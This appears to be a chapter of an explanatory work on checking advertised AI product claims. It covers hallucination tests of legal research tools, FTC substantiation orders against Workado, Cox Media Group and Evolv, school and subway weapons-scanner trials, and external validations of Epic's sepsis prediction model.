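Lawyers can spot a bad legal document more easily than DoNotPay's customers can, but AI research tools can mislead them too. Language models hallucinate, and judges have fined lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases ChatGPT made up. Legal publishers offered tools meant to prevent this, which first search a database of real legal documents and then have the model write an answer from the results. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and Thomson Reuters said its tools avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content of Westlaw, its legal database.

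Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in 2024 for *Hallucination-Free?*. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, wrote more than 200 questions and registered them before testing, so that they could not select questions a product had got wrong. Some asked about general legal doctrine, some about the law of a particular place or time, and some about simple facts. Others contained a false premise. One asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case, when she had joined the majority.

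The researchers graded the answers by hand. An answer was accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it. It was a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. The researchers counted refusals, and correct answers that lacked supporting citations, as incomplete.

| Product | Accurate | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% |
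| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 17% |
| GPT-4, without a legal database | 49% | 43% |

The legal products hallucinated less than GPT-4, so searching a database helped, but a tool can still find the wrong document or misread the right one. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The answer linked to the real case that set out the test, so checking that the case existed would not have revealed the error.

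The vendors disputed the results. The first version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not the Westlaw tool, and Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had chosen the wrong product, since Practical Law is a library of practical guidance and not a tool for researching case law. The researchers replied that the company had refused their request for access to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. The company said its own tests had found about 90% accuracy. Without seeing those tests, a law firm couldn't tell how much of the gap between 90% and the study's 42% came from easier questions and how much from more generous grading.

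LexisNexis answered that it had promised real citations, not perfect answers. This disputes what the ad claims, which is the first step of the substantiation rule. The study does not refute the claim if a reasonable lawyer would understand "hallucination-free linked legal citations" to mean only that every link leads to a real document. But if the lawyer would expect the document to support the answer, a rate of 17% easily refutes it.

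The questions were not a random sample of what lawyers ask, and some were deliberately tricky, so the rates do not show how often a firm would encounter hallucinations in ordinary work. This would seriously weaken a test of the claim that a product "rarely" hallucinates, but it matters much less for the claim that a product never does, because a handful of clear errors is enough to disprove that.

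The rates are now out of date, as vendors have changed their products and can use far stronger models. Later tests of legal AI have had more favorable results. Vals AI, an evaluation company, published a *Legal AI Report* on legal research in October 2025. Three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT all scored between 74% and 78% overall, against 69% for a group of lawyers. However, vendors chose whether to take part, and neither Lexis nor Westlaw was in the comparison, so the report can't show whether the products in the Stanford study have improved.

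*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which law students completed legal tasks with or without AI. Students who used Vincent AI, a tool that searches a legal database, produced about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. Those who used o1-preview, a general-purpose OpenAI model, produced more. The trial assessed the students' finished work, which is closer to what a client cares about than the tool's raw answers. But students on set tasks may check their sources more carefully than a busy lawyer would, and both tools are now out of date.

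A lawyer judging a particular product on sale in late 2026 would need current evidence from its vendor. The substantiation rule requires the vendor to have such evidence for any objective claim it makes.

### Workado's borrowed test results

Unlike DoNotPay, Workado had test results for its AI-text detector, but they did not support its advertising claims. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the detector was a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis. The students trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and tested it on separate data. Workado used the model without adjusting it and advertised the students' 98.3% accuracy figure for academic text to people who were mostly checking marketing copy. It also said that the detector worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, none of which the students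 had used in training.

The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written text. The complaint thus shows that the 53% figure is a sensitivity, and that the FTC's press office was wrong to present it as the detector's overall accuracy.

The difference matters to a writer whose work goes through such a detector. If both figures came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector would have correctly identified about 96% of the human texts, since the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%. It would have missed nearly half of the AI texts but wrongly flagged only about one human text in 24, whereas a coin toss would flag one in two. This is only a rough reconstruction, because the complaint does not give the proportions of the mixture. Still,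 it shows why "no better than a coin toss" fairly describes how the detector handled AI text, but not the product as a whole.

Workado could have discovered the problem by reading the rest of the students' results. In the FTC's final order against Workado, LLC, issued in August 2025, the agency went into more detail about testing than it had with DoNotPay. Workado's evidence must be timely as well as sufficient, and the company must hold it each time it repeats a claim. This suits a detector whose targets change whenever an AI company releases a new model. Workado must also keep records of:

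- its test data, where the data came from and how it was processed
- the steps it took to keep training data out of the tests
- its reasons for thinking that the test data suits the way customers will use the product
- its statistical analysis, including tables of right and wrong results

This is a good list of what an outsider would need to check a capability claim, but Workado only has to keep the records, not publish them. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make the company submit its detector to independent testing, and one also wanted it to post the detector's performance on its website. The FTC declined both requests. It agreed that evidence "can include independent testing" but considered the ban on unsupported claims sufficient. Workado paid nothing, but according to the FTC, it faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation of the order.

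### Cox Media Group's "Active Listening"

Checking a claim about an AI product doesn't always require measuring accuracy, because sometimes the advertised system doesn't exist. Cox Media Group, an American media company, and two marketing firms told small businesses that their "Active Listening" service used AI to pick up relevant conversations from phones and other smart devices, and then aimed ads at people in the business's area. The FTC alleged in May 2026 that the service used no voice data, and that the companies were buying email lists from data brokers and reselling them at a large markup. It also alleged that the lists did not match the areas customers had chosen.

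An accuracy test would have been irrelevant here. A buyer could have learned more by asking to see where the audience data came from. The FTC added that if the service had worked as advertised, collecting people's voice data without adequate consent would itself have broken the law. It said that clicking through an app's terms of service did not count as consent to that collection.

The FTC announced the final orders on 27 August 2026. The companies must pay $930,000 in total, including $880,000 from Cox, and the orders last 20 years. None of the companies admitted wrongdoing. The terms listed in PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) forbid misrepresentation and require the companies to keep evidence for and against their claims. The article describes this as a duty to substantiate claims about voice data, consent and location, but the listed terms do not expressly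 require the evidence to exist before the claim, as the DoNotPay and Workado orders do. Cox is still subject to the general substantiation rule that applies to every advertiser.

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in July, warned that AI companies may deceive customers by steering a system's answers away from what customers reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) noted that hallucinations would not by themselves raise concerns under Section 5. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objected that the proposal identifies no deceived consumer and threatens free speech. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce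 Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objected that the proposal wrongly treats correcting bias as deception.

### What a rule enforced after sale can do

The main advantage of the substantiation rule is that the seller has to gather the evidence. The FTC did not have to show how many of DoNotPay's letters were defective or find a customer who had lost a case because of one. It has used the same powers against Evolv, a maker of weapons detectors. The Cox case shows that the FTC will also act for business customers, so a law firm that buys a research tool may be protected too.

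The rule also protects honest sellers from rivals who advertise untested figures. Without waiting for the FTC, those sellers can complain to the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own review body. According to BBB National Programs, the Division deals mostly with challenges between competitors. It can only make recommendations and can't award money.

But the rule works slowly, as the three cases show.

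| Company | When it made the claims | Final order | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | by January 2022 until at least November 2023 | January 2025 | $193,000 |
| Workado | November 2022 to June 2024 | August 2025 | none |
| Cox Media Group and partners | 2023 to mid-2024 | August 2026 | $930,000 |

In each case, the final order came more than a year after the last known date of the claims. DoNotPay's case also shows that a warning may achieve little. The State Bar of California opened an investigation in November 2021, and two months later the company's chief executive promised to stop using the "robot lawyer" slogan. According to the FTC, the slogan was still in app stores in November 2023. A refund does not help a customer who missed a filing deadline in the meantime because they relied on the service.

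Like warranty law, the rule does more for buyers than for other people a product harms. The FTC gave the example of a student wrongly accused of cheating because of a text detector. The rule gives that student no right to see the detector's error rate or challenge the result.

The rule's most fundamental limit is that it applies to claims, not products. Workado could comply by deleting "98%" from its website without changing the detector. The FTC had the company send customers a notice saying that it had stopped making the claim and hoped they would keep using the tool to improve their writing. The rule can also encourage vaguer advertising, because a seller who calls a product "cutting-edge" and makes no specific claims may have no duty to provide evidence. The FTC can limit this tactic by acting against implied claims, but it must first establish what the ad implied.

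The rule deters companies more when they think they are likely to be caught. The FTC had only two of its five seats filled when it approved the Cox orders, and in March 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order the FTC had issued in its own internal proceedings against Intuit, the maker of TurboTax. PPC Land notes that the ruling does not obviously affect settlements like those with Cox. It could still weaken the FTC's position in negotiating them, since a company that expects to win in court has less reason to settle.

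The FTC could reduce some of these limits without changing the basic rule. It could require a company that has made unsupported claims to publish its test results, as one of the groups in the Workado case suggested. Customers could then compare products. The FTC could also resume asking every seller in an industry for evidence at once. It stopped doing this because of the cost, but a request to the dozen or so leading sellers of legal research tools would be much smaller than the old inquiries and would show whether any of them had current evidence about hallucinations. Neither step would stop a company from selling an untested product if it made no claims about it. Preventing that would require premarket approval or some other duty that applies to the product itself.

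## Weapons detectors in schools and on the New York subway

Evolv Technologies had walk-through weapons scanners in more than 800 American schools by November 2024, when the FTC acted against its advertising. CurvePoint, a start-up spun out of Carnegie Mellon University, was still testing its detector in one Pennsylvania high school when the school switched it off after less than a year. It is hard to prove in a school that either product works, because students rarely bring weapons and nearly always bring laptops, which a detector must distinguish from weapons.

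### What Evolv advertised

Visitors walk through Evolv's main product, Express, without stopping or emptying their pockets. FTC commissioner Ferguson (2024) explained in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that Express uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and material of hidden objects. Software then assesses whether an object is likely to be a weapon. If so, a screen shows the guards where it is on the person's body, and they search the person.

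According to the FTC, Evolv advertised that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items, be faster and more accurate than metal detectors, and cut labor costs by 70%. Cera and Koppelman report in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* that Evolv advertised a speed of up to 3,600 people an hour.

Evolv also insisted that Express was not a metal detector. In its complaint, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the FTC called this "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanner detects only metallic objects and harmless ones can set it off. That seems a little too strong, since software that reliably distinguished guns from keys would be a real advance even if it detected only metal. Whether Evolv's software does this depends on its error rates, which depend on a sensitivity setting that the customer chooses. A higher setting catches more weapons but causes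 more false alarms.

### A test with known weapons

In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), based at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's Express scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. Testers carried weapons through it, so they knew how many it should have found. Evolv released a 25-page report in which the scanner did fairly well. A 52-page version became public only because someone mistakenly released it to IPVM, a research group that covers the security industry.

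According to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*, the longer report shows that Express detected most guns but missed micro-compact handguns on two passes, and detected only 58% of knives. The consumer group Truth in Advertising cites a BBC article that gives the corresponding 42% miss rate specifically for large knives. That would be worse for Evolv, since large knives should be easier to detect than small ones. The longer report also found that Express detected certain pistols only 92% of the time, and it recommended "full-transparency to potential customers".

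Evolv's marketing described the tester as "a trusted, fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped to design the experiment, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored luncheons at the center's conferences. Even if that is true, the test was useful, because the miss rates came from real weapons and reflect poorly on Evolv. But a school that read only the short report would have had no reason to worry about knives. Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* adds that Evolv also claimed the UK government had tested and approved its technology, which the BBC found to be untrue.

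### Knives and laptops

In October 2022, a student in Utica, New York, stabbed another with a seven-inch knife that had reportedly passed through an Express scanner. School officials then raised the sensitivity. According to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*, the false alarm rate doubled to 50%. Ferguson calls this figure a false positive rate, which would mean that the scanner flagged half of the students who had no weapon. (If only half of the alarms had been false, the district would have had an exceptionally good detector.)

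Louisville Public Media (2023) reports that the district stopped using the $3.7 million equipment and bought much cheaper metal detectors. The injured student is suing, and his lawyers say that Evolv and a second company failed to train staff and police to operate the scanners properly. Better training would not fix the district's problem with the settings, because it doesn't change which objects the software wrongly flags as weapons.

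The most detailed figures from ordinary use come from Dorchester County, Maryland. Cera and Koppelman obtained them through a public records request. Over seven months, the county's scanners raised 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans, and staff verified 123 weapons. The scanners raised an alert on 23% of scans, and one alert in 272 was correct (a positive predictive value of about 0.4%). Their article is otherwise favorable to Evolv, and its publisher's investment arm held Evolv shares at the time, so there was no obvious reason to make the false alarms look worse.

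Schools have changed their routines to avoid false alarms. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, students hold Chromebooks above their heads as they walk through the scanners, according to *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026). Evolv recommended conveyor belts to carry harmless items around the scanner, which makes screening slower and more like an ordinary metal-detector line. Granite School District in Utah pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for security staff to run the scanners, so staff account for nearly four-fifths of the cost over the four years.

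False alarms can also cause staff to miss real weapons. In Ambridge, Pennsylvania, a student got a gun into school in a backpack. Evolv told CBS News that its scanner "performed as intended and alerted on the student's backpack", but that the district failed to find the gun. That may well be true, but a guard who has searched 271 bags without finding a weapon is likely to search the next one less carefully, so the false alarm rate affects how many weapons the school stops.

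### The FTC's order

The FTC's complaint had two counts, one about the scanner's performance and the other about the supposedly independent test. A court approved the settlement on 5 December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), applies the substantiation rule to Evolv, which may not make claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labor costs or test results without competent and reliable evidence. It does not require Evolv to run new tests or publish old ones.

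Evolv also had to let some schools cancel their contracts within 60 days of receiving a notice. The right covered schools and districts that had signed between April 2022 and June 2023, with three exclusions:

- those that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying
- those that had bought 15 or more scanners
- those that had deployed additional scanners more than 45 days after their first

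Schools that cancelled owed nothing further but got no refund because, as Ferguson explains, the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC could not obtain money under the legal provision it was using here. Another commissioner, Holyoak, objected even to the right to cancel, saying it "rewrites existing contracts". Ferguson accepted it but thought the FTC was at the very edge of its authority.

According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), Evolv's offer to let school districts cancel affected about 237 of its 5,323 installed scanners. Blad reports that 65 districts received the offer and five asked to cancel. This suggests that most of the districts were content, although some may have stayed because cancelling would have meant finding a replacement mid-year and explaining to parents why they had bought the scanners.

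### Evolv's defence and its growth since

Evolv admitted no wrongdoing. It said that the case concerned past marketing language and that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". The order lets Evolv keep selling the same scanner, but the complaint alleged that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings, which is a criticism of the product as well as the advertising.

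The company's better argument is that its customers have seen the scanners work. In November 2024 Express identified a gun that a 16-year-old was trying to bring into a high school in Champaign, Illinois. Rio Rancho schools in New Mexico said their own accuracy tests exceeded expectations. In Madera, California, the school district's safety director had law enforcement officers walk through with "every weapon imaginable" and was satisfied, though he acknowledged some small knives could get through on lighter settings. Walking known weapons through the scanner is the right kind of test, but other districts can't learn much from it without knowing how many times weapons were carried through and how many times the scanner missed them.

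Some districts also report that students now bring fewer weapons. Cera and Koppelman cite a 71% fall in weapons-related incidents during a pilot in Alexandria, Virginia, and a 72% fall in weapons other than firearms in Prince William County. If the scanners caused these falls, they are valuable even if they miss many knives, because students who believe a detector works are less likely to try to bring a weapon past it. But neither figure comes with a comparison to similar schools without scanners, and districts tend to buy security equipment after a bad year, so incidents would probably have fallen anyway. A district that can't equip all its schools at once could choose at random which schools get scanners first and compare them with those still waiting.

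Evolv has kept growing, adding 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). It may gain more if states require schools to screen for weapons. By March 2026, Georgia's House had passed a bill that would require screening, though schools could also use ordinary metal detectors, and legislators in South Carolina and Rhode Island had proposed similar bills.

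Express also has a federal designation under the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law that limits what sellers of anti-terrorism products can owe if people sue them after an attack. Evolv's bag scanner, eXpedite, received one in June, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026). The law requires the Department of Homeland Security to consider whether the government has already used a product or the seller has demonstrated "substantial utility and effectiveness", along with any scientific studies that are feasible. It also lists factors unrelated to performance, such as whether the seller would hold the product back without the protection. It sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum false alarm rate. A school can reasonably take the designation as a sign that officials have looked at the scanner, but the designation doesn't show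 how many knives the scanner misses.

### The New York subway pilot

In March 2024 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, introduced an Evolv scanner at a news conference in a Manhattan subway station. Fortune (2024) reported that the police would use scanners in some stations to "further evaluate the equipment's effectiveness". Adams later told CBS News that every turnstile would eventually be able to detect whether someone was carrying a gun. But Evolv's chief executive at the time said the subway wasn't a good use case, according to Gizmodo.

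The police ran the pilot at 20 stations for 30 days that summer. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports that they published the results in a four-sentence statement. The 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives but no guns. If each knife set off one alarm, 12 of 130 alarms were right, or about 9%. The true share may be lower, because some of the knives may have been tools that riders are allowed to carry, and the police would not say whether they were illegal.

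The false alarm rate was 4.3% of scans, far below Dorchester's 23%. Subway riders may carry fewer of the harmless items that set off the scanner, or the police may have used a lower sensitivity setting, which would have let more knives through. Even a 4.3% rate would mean 43,000 false alarms for every million riders scanned.

The pilot could not measure how many weapons the scanners missed. Officers learned what a rider was carrying only if the scanner raised an alarm and they searched the rider. The other 2,619 or so scans simply went down as quiet, whether the rider had a knife or not. Nobody knew how many weapons riders had carried, so nobody could calculate the scanners' sensitivity. The published results fit any of these cases:

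| Knives detected | Knives missed | Sensitivity to knives |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 100% |
| 12 | 9 | 57% |
| 12 | 36 | 25% |

The middle row is roughly what the stadium test would predict. The pilot gives even less information about guns. If one rider in 5,000 carried a gun, a perfect scanner would more likely than not have found none in 2,749 scans, the same result as a scanner that couldn't detect guns. The police also did not say how many riders refused a search, and a rider with a gun had good reason to refuse or to use another entrance.

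A longer pilot would not fix this, because it would add more scans that set off no alarm, and the police would still not know whether those riders were carrying weapons. The police could have hand-searched a random sample of the riders who set off no alarm, but that is intrusive and inefficient. If the scanners had missed nine knives, officers would have had to search about 300 people to find one.

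The police could much more easily send plain-clothes officers through with unloaded guns and sheathed knives, without telling the screeners. If the scanner detected a given pistol on 60 passes out of 60, the police could conclude with 95% confidence that it would detect that pistol, carried in that way, at least about 95% of the time. The exercise would take an afternoon and would also test the screening officers, who have to find the weapon after the alarm.

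The FTC's order excluded schools that had run a 30-day pilot from the right to cancel. The exclusion makes sense for complaints about false alarms and staffing, which a school would notice in the first week. It makes less sense for missed weapons, because a school whose pilot involved only its own students could have finished it without learning that the scanner might miss four knives in ten.

### CurvePoint at Hempfield Area High School

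CurvePoint's detector, Wi-AI, uses Wi-Fi signals. Sensors near a school entrance measure how people and the things they carry reflect and distort the signals, and software alerts selected staff if it finds the pattern of a concealed gun. Reese (2025) reports in *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* that CurvePoint planned to try the system in 15 school districts, with free installation. Hempfield's school board agreed to pay $60,000 a year for the first three years, and in December 2025 the company installed the system at five of the high school's doorways.

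CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, gave reporters similar figures but described them differently. He told Reese that Wi-AI achieved 95% accuracy and a 4% false positive rate in laboratory tests. In CBS News' *How AI technology could help Pittsburgh-area schools enhance security*, he said "the current model operates at a 95% accuracy". StateScoop's *New gun-detection system uses Wi-Fi to sense concealed weapons* described 95% as a commitment to the first group of schools, which would pay nothing if the system fell short of agreed criteria. A laboratory result, a claim about the current product and a promise need different evidence, and nobody outside the company had checked any of them. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union challenged CurvePoint to pay for an independent evaluation and publish all the data. Smith said he would be happy to discuss one once the system was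 online.

By November 2026, Hempfield had switched the system off. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the system had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, which could have made Wi-AI the school's main security system. "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much," the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, told the local station WTAE. Neither he nor the company gave the actual figure.

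The district will get its money back because the system was never used full-time. Smith blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency" and said that Hempfield had been a testing and evaluation site "rather than an operational deployment". That describes the agreement fairly, and Smith had warned beforehand that a real school might contain weapons or hiding places that were new to the model. But it fits less well with the public claim, made in the week of installation, that the model already operated at 95%.

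Meeting the target might not have helped much. Suppose 1,000 students arrive within 25 minutes each morning, and 4% of them set off a false alarm. Staff would have to check 40 students, or one about every 38 seconds. Over a 180-day year, there would be 7,200 false alarms. If students brought in a gun ten times that year, a detector with 95% sensitivity would catch nine or ten of them, and about one alarm in 750 would be for a real gun.

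The harm from each false alarm depends on who responds. In October 2025, police handcuffed a student in Baltimore County, Maryland, after a camera-based system from another company, Omnilert, misidentified a bag of chips as a gun. CurvePoint's plan to quietly alert a few staff members is better than a police response, but those staff would still have to respond to all 40 students.

The trial did protect Hempfield from the kind of loss Utica suffered. The district kept using its OpenGate walk-through detectors throughout the trial. WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026) reports that the district is now buying more of them for its five elementary schools, using $121,000 from a federal grant. But Hempfield could see that Wi-AI was failing because it raised so many alarms. If the system had missed guns while raising few alarms, staff would have seen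 students enter smoothly and might have made it their main detector.

Holtzman says the district is open to testing CurvePoint's technology again. Before another test, the district could set a maximum number of false alarms per morning. It could also ask someone with no stake in the company to carry dummy guns and plenty of binders through both Wi-AI and the OpenGate detectors.

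## The Epic sepsis alarm and testing at other hospitals

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory reaction to an infection, in which the patient's organs begin to fail. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing, so an alarm that warned them a few hours sooner could be very valuable. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records to hospitals, released a sepsis alarm in 2018.

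The Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, using what staff have entered in the patient's record. The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. One input was whether the patient was getting antibiotics, which later looked like a mistake. Each hospital chooses the score at which the system alerts staff, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

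Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015 at three health systems. Epic told its customers to expect an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). More than half of American hospitals and health systems already used Epic's records software, which included the model. By 2021 hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model, although nobody outside the company had evaluated it adequately. Health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

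### The Michigan validation

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan, including Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They compared the model's scores with what happened to patients during 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. A score of 6 or more counted as an alarm.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
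|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33%. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, far below the range Epic reported.

The value of checking eight patients to find one case of a deadly illness depends partly on whether doctors would otherwise have missed it. Most of the 843 patients whom the model correctly flagged got antibiotics in time, and the alerts don't explain this, because the researchers had left out stays in which alerts could have influenced treatment. Only the other 183 did not get timely antibiotics, so the alarm could have sped up treatment for at most one in every 38 patients it flagged, rightly or wrongly.

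Epic replied that hospitals could choose a different threshold. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as saying that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, "would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses". That is true, but at a higher threshold the model would also have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The AUROC would not have changed, because it is calculated across all thresholds.

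Singh thought the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

### Definitions of sepsis and differences between hospitals

No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so anyone validating a model on thousands of records needs a rule for deciding which patients had it. Epic had used billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. Singh objected that a model built this way predicts the sepsis that clinicians recognise, although an alarm is most needed for the cases they miss. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

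Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the choice of definition affects a model's results. They ran a later version of Epic's model on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in New England and compared the same scores against three standard definitions. Sepsis-3, which is common in clinical research, gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89. The definition that hospitals use for federal quality reporting gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94, and the CDC's surveillance definition gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85. A vendor could honestly quote any of these figures, so a hospital comparing two products would need to know whether both vendors had used the same definition.

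Patients also differ from one hospital to the next. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the first version at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer or multiple illnesses were more common. A very sick patient may have a fast pulse and abnormal blood results for several reasons, which makes sepsis harder to pick out. Dutta and colleagues saw the same pattern within hospitals. The AUROC they found for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

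In the nine-hospital study, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). Even the best of the nine was below the bottom of Epic's range, so variation between hospitals can't explain the whole gap. Patel and colleagues combined these results with those of two Michigan studies and got an average of 0.65. They warn that this average is a poor guide to any particular hospital because the results vary so much.

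### Alarms that come after the doctor has acted

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10 a.m. and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The antibiotics raise the patient's score, the system sends an alert at 10:15, and at noon the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who counts every prediction made before noon will credit the model with a warning nearly two hours early, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the alert. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

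Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis) as a sign that a clinician had recognised possible sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers then graded each stay on its highest sepsis score up to each of three cut-off times.

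| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model on the same patients thus looks excellent, mediocre or useless, depending on which predictions the evaluation includes. In the last row, which matters most to a doctor hoping for a warning, the model did no better than guessing.

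Leakage may not account for the whole drop. Earlier predictions are harder for any model because the record contains less data. The typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders when a clinician first acted, and 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. This suggests that a good part of the drop came from having less data, and the rest from Epic's reliance on what clinicians had already done.

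The AUROC was still only 0.55 when the researchers counted every prediction up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids. This cut-off may be a little fairer to Epic than the strictest one, because a doctor who orders a lactate test may still be undecided, and an alert at that point could get the patient antibiotics sooner.

### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the single formula with a large set of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before, and uses the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. It still takes medication records as inputs. The biggest change is that a hospital can retrain the model on its own past patients. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters for this.

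Wong and colleagues compared the two versions of Epic's sepsis model on the same 227,091 visits to four health systems, all of which had retrained the new version. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time outside researchers broadly confirmed the company's claim. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

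| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold needed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but its alarms were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The thresholds are also a practical problem, because Michigan would have missed well over 40% of its sepsis cases if it had copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35.

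The label leakage is mostly gone. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC under Sepsis-3 when they stopped counting predictions at the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. Stopping at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, although a summary measure of how often the alarms were right rose.

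These improvements are real, but comparing the new figures with the 0.63 from 2021 exaggerates them. The 2021 study covered only patients admitted to hospital, whereas the newer ones include emergency visits. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Patients with minor problems, such as a sprained ankle, are fairly easy to tell from patients with sepsis, so including them raises the AUROC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the new model's AUROC was 0.75, not 0.89.

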